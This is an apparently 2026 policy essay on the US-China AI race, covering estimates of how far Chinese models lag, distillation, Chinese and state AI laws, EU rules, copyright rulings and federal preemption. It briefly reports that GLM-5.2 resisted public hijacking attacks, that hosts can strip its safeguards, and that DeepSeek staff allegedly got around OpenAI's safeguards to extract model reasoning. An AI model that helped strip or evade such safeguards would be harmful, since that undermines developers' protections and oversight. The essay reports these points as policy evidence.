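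Vulnerability to hijacking is not a permanent feature of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. The model also held out longer against custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts the model can remove its safeguards.

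Lehane also warned that Beijing could make DeepSeek tamper with its models. A buyer can test downloaded weights for tampering, but the House Homeland Security Committee cautions that Chinese models' behavior "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Lehane applied his warning to critical infrastructure, where this risk is a decent reason for caution even without a known case of tampering.

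### The size of the American lead

Two months after Lehane called the American lead "not wide" and narrowing, Cruz asked Altman how big a deal DeepSeek was. "Not a huge deal," Altman replied. He said DeepSeek had made a good open-weight model and a briefly popular app, and he expected more great models from its talented researchers. He said he would worry if the app seemed likely to displace American ones, but it did not. In his opening remarks, he had said he was proud that "America is leading in AI so significantly".

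The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because DeepSeek could be a modest event in itself and still show that China was close behind. Altman also told the senators that the lead was probably not long. But the emphasis changed a lot in eight weeks. The government's emphasis has changed too. When CAISI published its September 2025 tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

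The most careful public estimate of the gap comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and takes the chance that the model solves the task to be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

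When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks. It drew one trend line through the best American models over time and another through the best Chinese ones, and the distance between the lines gives the lag in months. On the ability scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

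By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is level with American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On public benchmarks V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5, scoring 90% against 96% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On tests whose questions are not public, it falls well behind, scoring 44% against 78% at porting software between programming languages and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. The private tests deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to public ones, deliberately or not. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which matters because the agency's boss had already declared a winner.

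Later estimates of the gap vary. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That put it six months behind overall, and CAISI judged it about four months behind in hacking skills. The same month Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model, but cited a joint US-UK government assessment to qualify Moonshot's claim. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a September estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach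 nine months.

Estimates of the American lead range from four to nine months, probably more because they used different models and tests than because the lead changed. The whole range supports the claim that the lead is "not wide". The evidence that it is "narrowing" is weaker, because CAISI found that the lead tends to stay at roughly eight months. R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so DeepSeek was arguably closer to the frontier in January 2025 than in April 2026. CAISI's estimate also covers only released models, and either side may have better ones that it has not released.

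DeepSeek has gained ground on price. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Customers who care more about price than about the last eight months of progress may already prefer V4.

### Chips, talent and distillation

Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the American ban on advanced chips. The 2026 fundraising suggests that the ban is still a problem, and that paying for chips has become one too. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what it costs in most countries. According to 智东西's summary, this was one reason DeepSeek doubled the size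 of the round. However, the controls have not kept all restricted chips out of China. The House investigators cited an estimate that DeepSeek had some 60,000 Nvidia chips by early 2025, including 10,000 H100s, which the United States did not allow into China.

People argue much more about distillation. OpenAI told the House investigators that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. The investigators concluded that DeepSeek had very likely distilled American models in breach of their terms of use. The House Homeland Security Committee went further in November 2026, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models.

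Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), found less agreement. One unnamed US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and nobody outside the companies can see what went into the training data. The second view seems more plausible for DeepSeek, since distillation can't explain how it made its models so cheap to run, and Altman himself credited its researchers with great work. Ahmed ties the possible nine-month gap partly to a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese models do fall back as they lose access to US models, that would support the official's view, though tighter export controls could have the same effect.

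Whether Chinese labs learn largely from American models matters for OpenAI's argument. If they do, an American lab that moves faster also gives them a better model to copy. The obvious remedies would be account checks, monitoring and better security, while lighter safety rules would do little to prevent copying.

### The rules Chinese developers work under

OpenAI complains that state laws hardly touch Chinese companies, but those companies face rules at home that are in one respect stricter than anything SB 1047 proposed. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could sway public opinion, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The developer applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and officials test the model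 themselves. Although the law calls this a filing, it is in effect prior approval, because a company can't launch to the Chinese public until the regulator accepts the filing.

China's AI rules aim mainly to control what models say. The measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A 2024 technical standard for assessing models lists 31 risks, with political content first and discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights further down. The developer must test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

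A safety license of the kind Altman proposed in 2023 would depend on whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. The Chinese standard barely covers these risks. This is consistent with CAISI's findings that DeepSeek's models repeat Party narratives even when the American agency runs them on its own machines, and that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions that American models refuse. China's rules also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, not research or services for users abroad, so they do little to stop a company from publishing its weights for the rest of the world.

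Chinese developers therefore face stricter rules than American ones when they launch a chatbot at home, but looser ones on catastrophic risk. They also deal mainly with one national regulator, which is roughly what OpenAI wants in the United States. The filing rule had been in force for well over a year when DeepSeek released R1, so prior approval of this kind did not stop a Chinese company from getting within months of the frontier. This is weak evidence about American licensing, because checking a chatbot's politics is different from checking whether it can help build a weapon, and perhaps quicker.

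Since September 2025 China has required labels on AI-generated content, much as OpenAI's Blueprint had recommended. The Chinese government planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but left it off its 2025 agenda. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If those standards are binding and cover severe risks, Chinese developers will lose much of the advantage OpenAI attributed to them.

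## Whether the rules OpenAI opposed slow American developers

The American lead is only four to nine months, so even a modest delay from regulation could matter, but OpenAI did not estimate the delay in March 2025. Its claim that regulation slows American developers can now be checked against California's frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, court rulings on AI training, and a year and a half of debate in Congress over preemption.

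### State laws

Very few of the 781 bills Lehane cited were about frontier models. Such bills appeared in only a handful of states in 2025, including California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, and two became law that year. Illinois lawmakers passed a third, SB 315, in 2026. Thirty-eight states adopted about 100 AI measures of all kinds in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

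The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Every developer the law covers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must not punish whistleblowers.

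The big labs were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. A developer meets the reporting duty for a new model by including the required information in its system card, the safety document that labs usually publish with a release. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out SB 1047's pre-training procedures, annual audits and shutdown requirement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, which lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue.

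New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has had little chance to slow developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended act "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows the same computing and revenue thresholds in both laws. But New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident, requires developers to disclose their owners, and fines repeat violations up to $3 million. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

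There are so far three sets of rules on frontier safety, not the 50 Altman worried about. The first two are similar enough that a company could comply with both by following the stricter version of each duty everywhere. Companies would still have to duplicate some work, and a fourth or fifth state could easily adopt different rules.

I would not put much weight on any estimate of the cost, and there is no measured figure for SB 53.

 

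*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviews cost estimates for other AI rules and calls them "notoriously unreliable". One of those rules, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, allows a rough comparison with SB 53. It would require frontier developers to report to the department every quarter on their training runs and safety tests. The department estimated that this would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time employees. Even if the true cost of SB 53 were twenty times as high, it would be small for companies with revenues above $500 million.

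Releases did not visibly slow after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI took about four months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025, and it had GPT-5.5 out by the spring. Version numbers are a crude measure, and nobody knows how fast the labs would have moved without the law. The later part of 2026 is a poor test, because by September Altman was saying that OpenAI would slow down for safety reasons. The evidence also covers only a light disclosure law, and SB 1047 might have slowed developers more.

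Lehane's complaint that state laws hardly touch Chinese companies is right in practice, though not because the laws exempt them. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any "person" who trains a large enough model, and publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But DeepSeek's models of early 2025 were too small. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model underneath R1, which gives

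6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek trained its model with about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to bring it under California's law, and an American lab that used as little would be exempt too. If a later Chinese model exceeds the threshold, California could sue its developer but would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The state could more easily enforce a fine against Alibaba, which sells cloud services in the United States, than against DeepSeek.

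### Prior approval

SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have required them to get approval first. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require prior approval either. Cruz's phrase "California DMV" fits an early draft of SB 1047 better. That draft, as posted on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to receive developers' filings, but lawmakers removed the division before they passed the bill.

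Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the models from theft and notify the European Commission. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but developers don't need its approval before release. Cruz's argument was stronger for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers of those systems must complete a conformity assessment before selling them. In most cases they do it themselves, but some products, such as medical devices, need an outside body's approval.

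Schatz was therefore right to object that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval. The closest proposal in Congress was an outline published in 2023 by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which called for licensing advanced models. Altman had recommended much the same to the Senate four months earlier.

Altman's example of the harm was that some features reach European users late. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached most of the EU in February 2025, more than eleven weeks after its American launch, and ChatGPT's advanced voice mode came about a month late. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they can't have directly caused either delay. Privacy law is a likelier reason, perhaps along with uncertainty about what the AI Act would require. The delays also lost OpenAI some European sales, but they didn't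 hold up the models themselves, which Americans were already using. They are evidence that regulation can delay a product in the regulated market, but they don't show that it would make America lose the race.

The federal government has since moved closer to prior approval than anything Altman was asked about. Mitchell reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that, under a 2026 executive order, the government asked some companies for 30 days to review frontier models before release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes those reviews as voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI criticized a separate federal action against one AI company, in which officials improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. So the lack of a statute did not protect developers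 from abrupt intervention, and a clear law might have served them better.

Dario Amodei went further in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the government be able to block risky training, which it could do well before a model is ready for release. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. By OpenAI's 2025 reasoning, this wait would be damaging. If it delayed progress day for day and Chinese developers did not wait, a single pause would use up between about a fifth and three quarters of a four-to-nine-month lead. The trade-off OpenAI described is real here, and the case for accepting it depends on how dangerous the next model is.

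### Copyright

Lehane's prediction that the race would be "effectively over" without fair use depends on the uncertain assumptions that American labs could not pay for the works they need and that Chinese labs can use them freely.

The US Copyright Office published a draft report on AI training on 9 May 2025, the day after Altman testified. The office concluded that only some training would be fair use. Research was more likely to qualify, but commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing material, especially from pirated copies, went beyond the established limits of fair use. The office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

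Two federal judges in California ruled the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was highly transformative and fair use, and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that keeping a library of millions of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. He also rejected the argument OpenAI had made to the White House, calling the idea that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that if the works were as necessary as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

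In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works. The month before, it had reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion, so the settlement came to a little under 30% of a year's revenue at that rate. But Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors, and it kept developing frontier models. The settlement covered past piracy and gave Anthropic no license for future training, so the amount is not a market price for training data.

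The best support for OpenAI's position is the amount a jury could have awarded. American law normally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for willful infringement. For 482,000 works, that is about $360 million to $72 billion. If a court ruled that training itself was infringement, damages for everything in a model's training data could bankrupt a company that could easily have afforded licenses. Congress could prevent that by capping damages, without making the works free to use.

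*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein let the main infringement claims go ahead in spring 2025, and in January 2026 he upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. The court had not ruled on fair use by then. Newspapers may find it easier than novelists to show market harm, because a chatbot's news summary can replace a visit to the newspaper's site.

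As written, Chinese law is no more permissive than American law. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to use lawfully sourced training data and respect intellectual property, and China's copyright statute has no specific exception for AI training. Chinese courts have been more relaxed. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI service liable for producing images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but awarded only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. In a similar case, courts in Hangzhou awarded 30,000 yuan and favored a lenient approach to training itself. Both cases mainly concerned what the services produced. Lehane is probably right that Chinese developers run less legal risk, but "unfettered" access is an overstatement.

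The executive branch has partly adopted OpenAI's view. When Trump launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from, although the plan did not mention copyright. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House said that training is lawful but left the question to the courts. Some in Congress favor stronger protection for copyright holders. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes a draft bill from the same month that would let copyright holders seek subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their work, and deny fair use protection to derivative works that AI creates.

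### What became of the request for preemption

OSTP received more than 10,000 responses to its call for ideas, many from companies that also wanted fewer state rules. Overlap between OpenAI's requests and the government's actions is therefore poor evidence of OpenAI's influence.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, a much broader preemption than the one OpenAI had described in March. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill.

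Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from those with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department was supposed to list such laws by 11 March 2026 but had not published the list when Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) appeared in late April.

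That lawsuit concerned a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as lending and hiring, not frontier safety. The Justice Department said that America's success in the "AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on other states. The complaint therefore did not make the patchwork argument. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. Although Colorado retreated, the order did not stop other states. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

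On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to pair preemption with binding federal duties. It combined audits of frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. OpenAI had published its own plan for a binding framework two days earlier, but that plan can't have prompted the draft, which followed months of negotiation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would leave them in place.

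In July, the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill's preemption clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. State laws on how people use AI and on protecting minors would remain in force.

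In return, the federal duties would be heavier than California's. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the very largest would have to give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to their records. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Developers could release models without prior approval, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 on a final one, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer challenged it. The bill also covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which on its face includes Chinese companies that do business in the United States.

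The bill had not advanced by the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Republican leaders were divided on whether to act, and that Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a weak federal standard that would preempt state laws.

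No federal statute preempts state AI laws as of December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July under which federal law would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's, but the privacy group EPIC argues that the agency has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain. State laws would still differ under a federal floor, because any state could set stricter rules than Congress.
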